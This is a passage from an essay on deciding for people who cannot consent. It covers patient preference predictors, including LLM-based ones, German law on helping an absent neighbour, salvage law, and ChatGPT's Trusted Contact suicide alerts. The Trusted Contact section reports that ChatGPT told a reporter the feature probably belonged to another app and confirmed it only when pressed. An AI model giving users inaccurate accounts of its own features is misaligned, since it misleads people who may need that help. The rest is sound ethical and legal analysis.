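The patient's wishes may also change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked 5,711 patients in total about their goals or preferences at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answer. Researchers found more change when they asked more often. These figures include patients who later returned to their first answer, and the reviewers used the highest figure when a study gave several, so they do not mean that half of all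 patients end up wanting the opposite.

*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable answers about the importance of comfort, independence and three other priorities, but only 61% did so about extending life, the priority that matters most in deciding whether to continue S's feeding.

### Two proposed predictors

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that used no personal information. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. They applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies, adapting it where a scenario described the outlook only in words. The rule was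 right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

Surrogates were right more than half the time, which is better than a coin toss between two answers, so Earp and colleagues are too harsh in describing their accuracy as hovering around chance. But in these scenarios, relatives who had known the patient for years predicted the patient's choice no more accurately than a rule based on what most Americans want.

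In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe it in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how each characteristic relates to each choice. For an incapacitated patient, the doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and medical situation and receive the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. They thought that if 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his condition, this would be strong evidence that he would too.

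Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the result. It could help doctors and relatives in their discussion. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues proposed ten years later, known as the P4, would start from the patient's own words:

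1. Someone collects text that the patient wrote or that describes her, with her earlier permission if possible and otherwise with her surrogate's. This might include emails, blog posts, health records, transcripts of consultations and answers to questionnaires about treatment.
2. Engineers fine-tune a large language model on this text, which means training a ready-made model further so that its output follows her patterns more closely. They can give the medical material more influence by repeating it more often during training.
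3. Her doctors or family ask the model which treatment she would choose, and how certain and how strong that preference is. They can also ask how she would want others to decide, for example how much say her husband should have.
4. They weigh the answer with everything else they know about her.

For S, the survey-based predictor might predict that she would refuse the feeding, because most young women of her background would, while a model fine-tuned on her own writing might predict that she would want it. Engineers could also combine the two methods by training a model on survey data and then fine-tuning it on one person's writing. If they had too little text or time to fine-tune it, they could use the survey-based model alone.

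### What researchers have built

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, presented the first machine-learning predictor of this kind. They used answers from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues drew on, and predicted whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in hospital records, and a third added richer data on personal preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

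That is a modest success. In Meier's sample, 63.3% of people wanted CPR, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right that often. Starke's best result is only about seven percentage points higher, though the comparison is rough because Meier's sample contained only couples. The survey question was also about CPR in people's current state of health, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would want after six months without awareness.

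Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, reported a much higher figure from a much smaller study. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 trained ACPAgent, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to speak for them in decisions about CPR. They listed the activities and goals they valued and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each, they made their own choice, read the agent's recommendation and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. The training consisted of adding each person's latest answers to the next prompt, and the language model itself did not change.

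The participants agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. In nine of those 65 they had first chosen the opposite, so the agent matched their initial choice in 56 cases, about 75%. The 86.7% measures how often people accepted a recommendation after reading an argument for it. In some of the nine cases, the person may have discovered what they really wanted, and in others they may have given way to a fluent explanation. An unconscious patient cannot read the explanation or correct it, so 75% is the better guide to how well the agent predicts. Even that figure is uncertain, because there were only 15 participants and all of them had just told the agent their preferences.

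Nobody has yet tested the full personalised predictor. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, write that they are still working on a prototype. They are encouraged by Starke's result and by a study outside medicine, in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. They also admit that no test can fully establish how accurate a predictor is. A patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction, and the illness may have changed a patient who recovers. Researchers can compare how well predictors and relatives guess people's choices in imaginary cases, but those people are not yet in the situation.

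### Objections to prediction

Many critics reject the survey-based predictor even if it is accurate. The man with Alzheimer's disease would go without antibiotics because of what other well-educated Native American men want, not for reasons of his own. Relatives also rely on things other than the patient's reasons, including their own wishes, but they can at least ask themselves what mattered to him.

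Many people still seem willing to accept a statistical forecast. In a survey of 1,169 people described in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2% would not. This weakens the objection for those who would welcome a predictor. But the survey result is also a population average, so the doctor cannot tell from it whether this man is among the 15.2% who would not want one.

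*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 liked the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. That fear is reasonable, because *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using personalised predictors in disputes over whether further treatment is worthwhile, and in these disputes a hospital may have its own reasons for wanting to stop.

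Bias in medical records could make the predictions worse for some groups. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders. A model trained on hospital records would learn this pattern. The difference may reflect mistrust of doctors or poor communication, but it may also reflect what some patients value. Forcing the model to predict refusal equally often for every group could therefore introduce new errors.

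Ahmad also argues that wrongly predicting a wish for a DNR order is worse than the opposite mistake, and suggests penalising it more heavily in training. The concern is sound, but a model adjusted in this way no longer gives its best estimate of what the patient wants, and a family reading the result would not know how much caution the engineers had built in. It seems better to report the unadjusted probability and let people decide how high it must be before anyone acts on it.

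A personalised predictor avoids some of these problems but may learn a patient's habits instead of his values. The records of Enoch's patient with the needle phobia might show one refused injection after another, and a model fine-tuned on them could correctly predict that he would refuse a transfusion, although the refusal has nothing to do with what he cares about. Social media posts raise a similar problem, since people often write them to please an audience. Earp and colleagues would let patients exclude material, such as old posts that no longer represent them, and would add questionnaires and exercises designed to bring out their values. These measures would help, but a person with the time and patience for them could probably also write an advance directive.

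Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, challenges the personalised version most forcefully. Suppose that S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live without awareness. Her family can learn more from the message than from a model trained on it, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in her own style, but it will be a population-based guess drawn from general training data.

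If S had left no statement of her values, the prediction of her wishes might depend partly on which model the hospital used. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models on two clinical cases and found that their default advice differed, with GPT-5.2 recommending more aggressive treatment than the model used for comparison. All four changed their recommendations when the researchers added a statement of the patient's values.

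Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's messages and records instead. Her proposed Patient Preference Retriever would show relevant statements word for word, with their date, source and context, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them.

This tool is better for a patient who wrote something relevant, but the argument treats relevant evidence as either present or absent, when it comes in degrees. A hundred remarks about independence, pain and hospitals might together reveal a preference that no single remark states, and a good model might detect it where a reader of extracts would not. Nobody has shown that a fine-tuned model can do this for medical choices, and until someone does, families have more reason to trust the patient's own sentences. If the patient wrote nothing relevant, it is more honest to give families a survey-based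 figure, because they can see that it describes other people.

### A 70% chance of refusal

Suppose a 72-year-old man is unconscious after a severe stroke, cannot breathe without a ventilator and has no advance directive. A predictor estimates a 70% chance that he would refuse the ventilator.

If the predictor is well calibrated, then of every 100 patients who receive this figure, about 70 would refuse and 30 would accept. (The 70.6% in the Swiss study is instead the share of all participants whose answer the model got right.) The doctor does not know which group this man is in. If she treats all 100, she treats 70 who would have refused, and if she treats none, she lets 30 die who would have wanted to live.

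Whether to act on a 70% forecast that a patient would refuse treatment depends on how bad each possible error is. Suppose wrongly letting a patient die is *k* times as bad as wrongly treating one. Withholding treatment then does less expected harm only if 30 × *k* is less than 70, so *k* must be below about 2.3. With a 90% forecast, the limit rises to 9. Many people would put *k* well above 2.3 if the patient might recover enough to talk to his family, and much lower if the best he could hope for was permanent unconsciousness. The same 70% forecast could therefore support different decisions for two patients.

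If he will die within minutes, the doctor should start the ventilator. A literal reading of the emergency exception makes this hard to justify, because Prosser and Keeton require that the patient would probably consent, and the forecast is that he probably would not. But Mrs Malette's judges relied on a card she had signed. Giving a statistical estimate the same power to prevent a rescue would be a large step, especially when the doctor can switch the ventilator off later.

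Once there is time, the forecast gives the doctor a reason to ask questions. She can tell the patient's wife the figure and what data it comes from, look for a directive that nobody has found, and ask what he said when friends or relatives were ill. She can also suggest continuing the ventilator for a fixed period and then reviewing the decision. If his wife remembers him watching his brother recover from a stroke and saying that he would want the same chance, the doctor has learned something about him that the model did not include. Using 70% as even a weak default would be hard to defend, because a frightened relative would have to prevent the mistake that the forecast implies in three cases out of ten.

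None of this would apply if the man had competently refused the ventilator himself, because the refusal would be his own choice, not because it would be more certain than a forecast. If the model had predicted a 95% chance that he would accept, and he then woke up, understood his situation and said no, his refusal would still bind the doctor. Even a 99% forecast of refusal would not be his choice, as DeGrazia and Millum argue about accurate predictions in general.

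Buchanan and Brock, quoted by Funer and Hempeler, call an advance directive "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing one is an act, not only evidence of what a person wants, much as signing a will does more than show who they would like to have their house. The person can also question a doctor before signing and withdraw the directive afterwards. Patients do not make predictions of their own choices in this way, and an incapacitated patient cannot withdraw one.

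A person can, however, adopt a forecast while still competent. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in their directives whether they wanted a surrogate or a predictor to guide their treatment. Earp and colleagues report a more recent suggestion that a personalised model could draft the directive for the person to correct and approve. If the man with the stroke had read, corrected and signed such a draft, his doctor could follow the man's own instructions instead of relying on the 70% figure.

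## Looking after an absent person's affairs: the German Civil Code

Outside hospitals, a person who cannot be reached for consent is often just away from home. Suppose Mr Brandt sees water running out of the cellar next door while his neighbour, Mrs Keller, is travelling. The cellar door is unlocked, so he could stop the flood and call a plumber, but she has not asked him to. He does not know whether she will pay the bill or whether he will have to pay for anything he breaks.

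Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code govern looking after another person's affairs without being asked. The Federal Ministry of Justice translates their title as "voluntary agency without specific authorisation", and lawyers elsewhere often use the Roman name, *negotiorum gestio*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Max-EuP 2012), later European lawyers turned the Roman rule into a flexible but unstructured way of reclaiming money. One influential opinion allowed a helper to claim even when the owner of the affairs had protested. Under the German Code, a helper's full claim normally depends on what the owner wants.

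The rules cover people who knowingly act for someone else without instructions or any other right to do so. Under section 687, they do not apply if Mr Brandt mends the pipe believing it is his own. If he knowingly treats her property as his, for instance by letting her spare room and keeping the rent, she may hold him to a helper's duties and claim the rent. If she does, she must compensate him for whatever she has gained from his efforts. When a helper knows the house is someone else's but is wrong about whose, the real owner has the rights and duties under section 686. Under section 682, a child who helps is liable only under the general rules on torts and on unjust enrichment (the duty to return gains one has no right to keep).

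### The owner is out of reach

Mrs Keller is trekking for three weeks without a phone when water leaks into her cellar. Mr Brandt hurries to the main valve, carelessly knocking over a mirror worth €200 on the way, and turns off the water. The cellar would still be mouldy long before she got home, so he pays €400 for a plumber and a drying machine.

Section 677 requires him to do the work as her interests demand, taking account of her actual or presumed will. If he knows she always uses a particular plumber, he should call that one. When a helper has no such clue, German lawyers infer the presumed will from the person's interests. In a model answer from the University of Göttingen, a man is too drunk to express a legally valid wish, and another driver, who has also been drinking, drives him home to keep him from driving himself. Getting home safely was in the man's interest, but being driven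 by someone who had been drinking was not, so the help did not match his presumed will.

Drying out a flooded cellar plainly suits Mrs Keller's interests and wishes. Under section 683, Mr Brandt can therefore reclaim his expenses as if she had asked him to do the job. Section 670 limits these to expenses he was entitled to consider necessary in the circumstances, though he need not have chosen the cheapest option that would have worked. He can claim them even if the plumber works carefully but the cellar is ruined anyway, because section 683 depends on whether taking on the job suited her interests and wishes, not on the outcome.

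Mr Brandt would find it harder to bill Mrs Keller for his own time that afternoon. In *Schuldrecht BT 3*, a casebook for law students, Langkamp (2019) imagines a retired teacher who finds a skateboarder bleeding and unconscious and drives him 70 kilometres to a hospital. The wound turns out to be a graze, and an emergency practice 5 kilometres away would have been enough. The teacher wants €42 for wear on his car and €80 for the private lessons he had to cancel. The €42 claim depends on whether he could reasonably have thought the hospital necessary when he set off. The €80 claim is more doubtful, because section 670 covers expenses and he did not spend that money.

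Under section 685, a helper has no claim if he did not mean to ask for the money back. Langkamp adds that this must be apparent to others, so Mr Brandt does not lose his claim merely by being neighbourly.

The mirror falls under section 680. A helper who is trying to avert imminent danger to the owner is liable only for damage caused intentionally or by gross negligence (serious carelessness). Weber (2022), in *Der unterschätzte § 680 BGB in der Klausurbearbeitung*, considers the section underrated and notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has ruled on it several times in recent years. The lower standard is sensible because people break things when they hurry, and a neighbour who feared having to pay for every breakage might not go in to help. The standard applies only during the emergency, so if Mr Brandt had broken the mirror a week later while collecting the drying machine, he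 would probably have to pay for it.

Mrs Keller therefore bears both the €400 bill and the €200 for the mirror, €600 in total. In return, Mr Brandt has to report to her, account for what he spent and hand over anything he received on her behalf, such as a refund from the plumber.

### The owner can answer the phone

Suppose that Mrs Keller is at work on the other side of town. Section 681 requires a helper to tell the owner as soon as appropriate and, unless delay is dangerous, to wait for a decision. Mr Brandt may still run to the valve before contacting her, and she still bears the loss of the mirror. Once the water is off, he has time to ring her and wait for her decision.

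She tells him that her brother, who is a plumber, will come that evening and charge her €100. She pays the €100 and Mr Brandt pays nothing. If she had instead asked him to find a plumber, he could have reclaimed the €400 under the ordinary rules for people who carry out a task on request.

If he spends the €400 without ringing her, section 681 does not specify how much he loses as a result. A court might allow his claim for €400 and deduct the €300 that Mrs Keller would have saved if he had asked. Or it might decide that the repair did not match her wishes, in which case section 684 would limit him to what she gained, which is the €100 she no longer has to pay her brother. Either way, he bears €300. He may have been right that she wanted the pipe mended, but she was entitled to decide who mended it and at what price.

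### The owner has said no

In the last version, Mrs Keller told Mr Brandt before she left to stay out of her cellar whatever happened, because builders were coming to rip it out. He sees the water and goes in anyway.

Section 678 applies when a helper takes on a job against the owner's actual or presumed will and ought to have realised this. The helper must then pay for any resulting damage, even if the work was faultless. Langkamp notes that an actual wish counts even if it is unreasonable or against the owner's own interests, much as a competent patient's refusal does. Mr Brandt therefore owes Mrs Keller €200 for the mirror, however careful he was.

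Another of Langkamp's cases shows how strict this rule is. A professional restorer keeps his tools in another man's cellar, where he sees a painting and offers to restore it. The owner says no, but the restorer does the work anyway, out of professional pride. While he is standing with an open pot of paint, someone suddenly pushes the door open, and the resulting accident ruins the picture. He could not have foreseen this, so he would not be liable under the ordinary law of negligence. But under section 678 he owes €2,000, because the picture would have been safe if he had respected the refusal.

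The restorer also gets nothing for his work. He can't claim expenses under section 683, and section 684 entitles him only to whatever the owner has gained. The owner had not wanted the restoration, so it saved him no money, and the added value was lost with the picture. Mr Brandt is in much the same position. Mrs Keller gained nothing from dry walls that her builders were about to remove, so he bears the €400 as well as the €200. If she would otherwise have had to hire a plumber, he could at least argue that he had saved her that expense.

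If she comes home and approves of what he did, section 684 gives him the claim to his expenses after all. Unlike a psychiatric patient's later gratitude, her approval does not have to show that she consented beforehand, because she is only agreeing to pay an amount she already knows.

### Duties that an owner cannot refuse

Section 679 lets a helper ignore the owner's opposition if, without help, the owner would fail to perform in time either a duty "the fulfilment of which is in the public interest" or a statutory duty to support someone. If water from Mrs Keller's cellar were running across the pavement and freezing, and she had a duty to keep the pavement safe, Mr Brandt could stop the leak despite her ban. Section 683 would then let him reclaim his costs from her. A neighbour who feeds a child whose father refuses to support it could likewise reclaim the cost from the father.

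The exception protects people to whom the owner owes something. It does not allow a helper to override the owner for her own good, so German lawyers disagree about whether it covers someone who prevents a suicide. Such a rescuer may be hurt, or may damage a coat or a car. If the person did not want to be saved, section 683 gives the rescuer no claim unless that opposition can be disregarded.

The drafters of the Code considered this case. Hager (2024), in *Der Retter des Suizidenten*, quotes their view that rescuing someone against that person's prohibition might be a moral duty, but that doing so at the person's expense certainly was not. Most German legal writers nevertheless came to treat the rescue as a standard example of help that the rescued person must pay for, because the rescuer, they reasoned, acts selflessly and from the highest motives. Hager says this is still the prevailing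 opinion but is losing ground.

Its supporters need a legal reason to disregard the person's wishes. Section 679 would apply directly only if people had a duty, owed in the public interest, to go on living. That became much harder to argue in February 2020, when the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to a self-determined death that includes the decision to end one's own life. Others apply the section by analogy, or point to the criminal law, which requires bystanders to help in an emergency. But that duty falls on the rescuer, and Langkamp observes that it concerns the general public and creates no special relationship with the person in danger. It therefore does not show who should pay, although it does seem unfair to make people help and then leave them with the cost. According to the Gulf Times, the Federal Court of Justice has also held that two doctors had no duty to save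 patients who had clearly wanted to die.

Hager concludes that the rescued person's will is decisive, but many rescuers still have a claim on this view. Some people who attempt suicide are appealing for help, so the rescue matches what they really want. Others are children, or are too ill to decide freely, and their opposition does not bind the rescuer. A bystander usually cannot tell which case they face, and has good reason to act before finding out. The drafters were right to separate the decision to rescue from the question of who pays. A rescuer may deserve compensation even when it would be wrong to demand it from the person who refused, and Germany's statutory accident insurance can provide some of it.

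Professional rescuers may also claim their costs. In a judgment translated by the University of Texas School of Law, a German court upheld in principle a fire service's claim for its costs under sections 683 and 670. It disagreed with the lower appeal court, which had reasoned that a fire service putting out a fire was only doing its own public duty.

### Surgeons and salvors

Mr Brandt could be less confident of getting his €400 back in England. Courts there often call uninvited helpers "officious" and refuse them payment. *Negotiorum Gestio* (2008) argues that this picture is misleading, and that English law lets some helpers recover their expenses and any loss they suffered while helping. Even on that view, the English rules differ greatly from the German ones.

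American judges have been more willing to award doctors payment. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), a passenger, A. M. Harrison, had been thrown from a streetcar in Arkansas and had struck his head on the pavement. A bystander sent for Dr Wisdom, who called in an experienced surgeon, Dr Abel. They opened Harrison's fractured skull, but he soon died without regaining consciousness. The doctors asked his estate for $2,000. A probate court allowed $400, and on appeal a jury awarded $650.

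The estate's administrator argued that Harrison had never agreed to anything, expressly or by implication. Chief Justice Hill accepted this but held that the estate must pay under a quasi-contract, in which the court treats the patient as having promised a reasonable fee although it knows he did not. Hill quoted an earlier judgment that called such a promise a legal fiction, "a mythical creation of the law", which judges use because justice requires a remedy. The fee did not depend on whether the operation had helped Harrison, since a surgeon who works with proper skill and care earns it even if the patient dies.

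The doctors did not keep their $650, however, because the trial judge had let the jury consider Harrison's wealth. Witnesses' estimates of the usual fee ranged from $100 to $2,000, and surgeons commonly charged richer patients more. Hill thought that custom might help show what a surgeon and a patient intended when they made an actual agreement. Harrison and his doctors had made none, so the estate owed a fair price for the work, "be the patient prince or pauper". It was also irrelevant that he was a bachelor whose money would go to nieces and nephews. The court sent the case back to have the amount decided again. Two judges agreed that the estate must pay but would have let the jury consider the estate's value.

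Nobody suggested that Harrison would have refused the operation. If he had carried a card like Mrs Malette's forbidding it, the fiction would have been much harder to defend, because a court would have had to imagine him promising to pay for something he had prohibited.

The law of the sea deals with that situation explicitly. Salvors, who rescue ships and cargo in danger, can earn a reward without a contract, but traditionally only if they succeed. The IMO's *International Convention on Salvage* (1989), in force since 1996, replaced a 1910 treaty based on this principle of "no cure, no pay". Under the old treaty, a salvor who towed a damaged tanker away from a vulnerable coast but failed to save the ship or its cargo got nothing. The 1989 convention was meant to correct this.

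Article 19 of the 1989 Convention, which the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* reproduces for the United Kingdom, denies payment for services given despite the "express and reasonable prohibition" of the ship's owner or master. The owner of other endangered property that has never been on board can also forbid salvage. Only an express refusal counts, so a salvor does not have to guess what a silent captain would want. The refusal must also be reasonable. If a captain stubbornly turns away a tug while the ship drifts towards rocks, the owner may still have to pay the salvor.

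German law has no such condition for an ordinary house. The condition is easier to accept at sea, where a captain's bad decision can drown the crew, destroy other people's cargo and pollute a coast. Mrs Keller's refusal would probably pass the test in Article 19 anyway, since she had already arranged for builders to rip out the cellar. Under German law, Mr Brandt would have had to pay the €600 himself even if she had refused only because she disliked him.

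## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: alerting others about a user at risk

Mrs Keller could have spared her neighbour most of his legal risk by telling him, before she left, what he was allowed to do while she was away. Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to make a similar arrangement for a suicidal crisis through a feature called Trusted Contact. They name one person, whom OpenAI may alert if a conversation suggests that the user is in serious danger. Unlike Mrs Keller, who was out of reach on her trek, a ChatGPT user is typing shortly before the alert goes out and may no longer want it sent.

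### From invitation to alert

OpenAI announced the feature on 7 May in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works in this order:

1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, aged at least 18 (19 in South Korea). OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* adds that the user must tick a consent box.
2. OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
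3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern.
4. If the systems detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app.

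The message gives the user's name, says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be cause for concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It leaves out what the user wrote. According to the sample in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it also admits that the system may have misread the conversation. The same help page makes the warning in step 4 a condition of everything after it, so if the user gets no warning, no reviewer sees the conversation and the contact hears nothing. (The announcement speaks of self-harm and the help page only of suicide, which leaves it unclear whether self-injury without suicidal thoughts can lead to an alert.)

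Users can remove their contact in the settings at any time, and the contact then gets a brief notice. Contacts can also withdraw by writing to the support team, but OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says that removal may take up to a week. During that time, an alert could still reach someone who has already asked to be removed.

OpenAI does not expect contacts to act as counsellors. Its *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask directly about suicide and to listen. If the user doesn't want to talk and seems able to stay safe, the contact should respect that. If the user may be in immediate danger, the contact should call the emergency services. A friend or relative with no training has to decide whether to make that call, as a counsellor does on the 988 Lifeline, but knows much less about what the user said.

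### A setting that few people come across

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of users in any given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's earlier story, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), calculates that this would be 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. The number is rough, and OpenAI warned in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that small differences in measurement can change it a good deal.

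If all those people had enrolled and each needed one review a week, OpenAI's reviewers would face about 8,000 cases an hour, or about 80 if one in a hundred had enrolled. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" unable to keep up with the disturbing material it has to read, so even 80 cases an hour could be a lot for that team.

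Enrolment may be too low for this to matter yet. In September 2026 the NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, a ChatGPT user, had never seen a mention of Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened her first account and saw no mention of the feature during sign-up. When Lim asked about it aloud, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, and that the chatbot "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and seems suicidal. The spokesperson described adoption as good but gave no figures.

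### Objecting to an alert

Suppose Anna, who has been suicidal before, names her sister as her Trusted Contact while she is well. If she understands the arrangement, she has actually consented to it, so nobody needs to presume her consent. But she may not have understood that OpenAI decides what counts as a serious concern, or that her sister may send the police if she cannot reach Anna.

In June, Anna has a very bad night. ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her sister, and she types, "Please don't tell her." OpenAI's announcement and help pages don't describe any way to object to a particular alert. Anna could remove her sister as a contact in the settings, but these sources don't explain whether that would stop a review already under way. Her sister would also get a notice of the removal, which might worry her enough to call.

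A person can normally withdraw consent. A patient who agreed to an operation on Monday may refuse it on Tuesday, and on that view Anna's message ends OpenAI's permission. Psychiatrists and philosophers have discussed an exception called a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Someone with a recurring illness uses one to authorise treatment that she expects to refuse when she is ill. A Ulysses contract gives an earlier decision more force than Mrs Malette's card did, because it overrules a person who can still speak for herself.

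Trusted Contact would be useful as a Ulysses contract, but Anna has not clearly made one. She agreed that OpenAI could alert her sister, but nobody asked her whether it should do so even if she objected. OpenAI could ask users this when they enrol. If Anna had answered yes in March, the reviewers would have a good reason to alert her sister in June. If she had answered no, they should not, though ChatGPT could keep encouraging her to ring a crisis line.

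Without her answer, the reviewers have to guess. A soft paternalist could defend sending the message if she seems too distressed to weigh anything, since it goes to someone she chose and intrudes on her far less than forced treatment would. This defence is much weaker if she calmly explains why she has changed her mind. She may also object to the contact rather than to help itself. A user who named her partner in March may be afraid of him by June, and an alert could then put her in more danger. The reviewers should check for this before they send anything, which would be easier if the warning invited the user to name somebody else.

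### Users who never enrolled

OpenAI cannot alert anyone about a user who has named no contact. It would be a mistake to treat these users as having refused, because many have never heard of the setting. But it would also be hard to justify presuming their consent, as doctors do with unconscious patients, when OpenAI can ask them, most obviously when they open an account. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the ideal would be to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI would then know which users had chosen to refuse.

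Asking during a crisis is better than not asking, but the answer is less reliable. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. They may refuse to name a friend for that reason. Lockman also thought people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts might be more reluctant to respond to a chatbot's suggestion.

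People who have been through such crises seem to like the idea of preparing for the next one. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads a suicide prevention charity, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups. They wanted to set up a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside described this contact, though, as somebody "they could reach out to" when their thoughts became overwhelming. That supports choosing a person in advance and suggesting how to start the conversation, but it is weaker evidence that they would want OpenAI to contact that person.

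### Alerts to parents

OpenAI sent alerts about teenagers before it offered them to adults. A parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 can link their accounts, and if reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent unless the parent has opted out. The company accepts more false alarms for teenagers. In *Introducing parental controls*, it acknowledged that it might sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

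Alerting a teenager's parent is easier to justify than alerting a stranger's relative, because parents are responsible for their children and a 13-year-old's refusal does not bind others as an adult's does. It is also less respectful of the teenager's choice. Anna chose her sister, whereas a teenager gets whichever parent linked the account, and that parent may be one reason the teenager is at risk.

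For *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested whether parents receive the alerts about teenagers. In 2026 it set up more than a dozen new accounts, each registered to a fictional teenager and linked to a parent. Testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for a few minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. In separate tests that ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. The first two came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The later two came within an hour but did not give the time of the conversation.

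Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious any one message is. That may be right, but OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before an alert can go out, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. The test shows that a parent cannot count on an alert, particularly in the first hours, but four alerts are too few to establish what triggers them. Faster alerts are possible, since some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes in Common Sense Media's other tests. These results are only indirect evidence about Trusted Contact, which also combines automated detection with human review.

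### Calling the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might refer a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring cases of self-harm, "to respect people's privacy". It was still considering whether to offer alerts to a user's chosen contact.

OpenAI has since taken a more active approach to threats to others. It told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had changed its referral protocol for cases involving violence. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, commits the company to notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a means or a time. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

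The April policy describes no police referral for adults who endanger only themselves. ChatGPT shows them local crisis services, encourages them to talk to professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases urges them to seek emergency help. The policy does not repeat the explicit assurance of 2025, so users have to infer from what it omits whether OpenAI might ever send the police. When OpenAI introduced parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact the emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

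OpenAI's policy makes more sense if it rests on the distinction Judge Wachtler drew, in the case of the nurse who refused blood, between danger to others and danger to oneself. Privacy cannot explain why OpenAI treats the two differently, since a conversation about attacking a neighbour is just as private as one about suicide. But Wachtler's distinction supports leaving suicidal users alone only if they are competent, and OpenAI's reviewers have no way to examine them.

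Police can also ask OpenAI for user data in an emergency. They and other agencies made ten such requests in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in one case, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The requests may concern emergencies other than suicide, so these figures do not show how often police were looking for a suicidal user.

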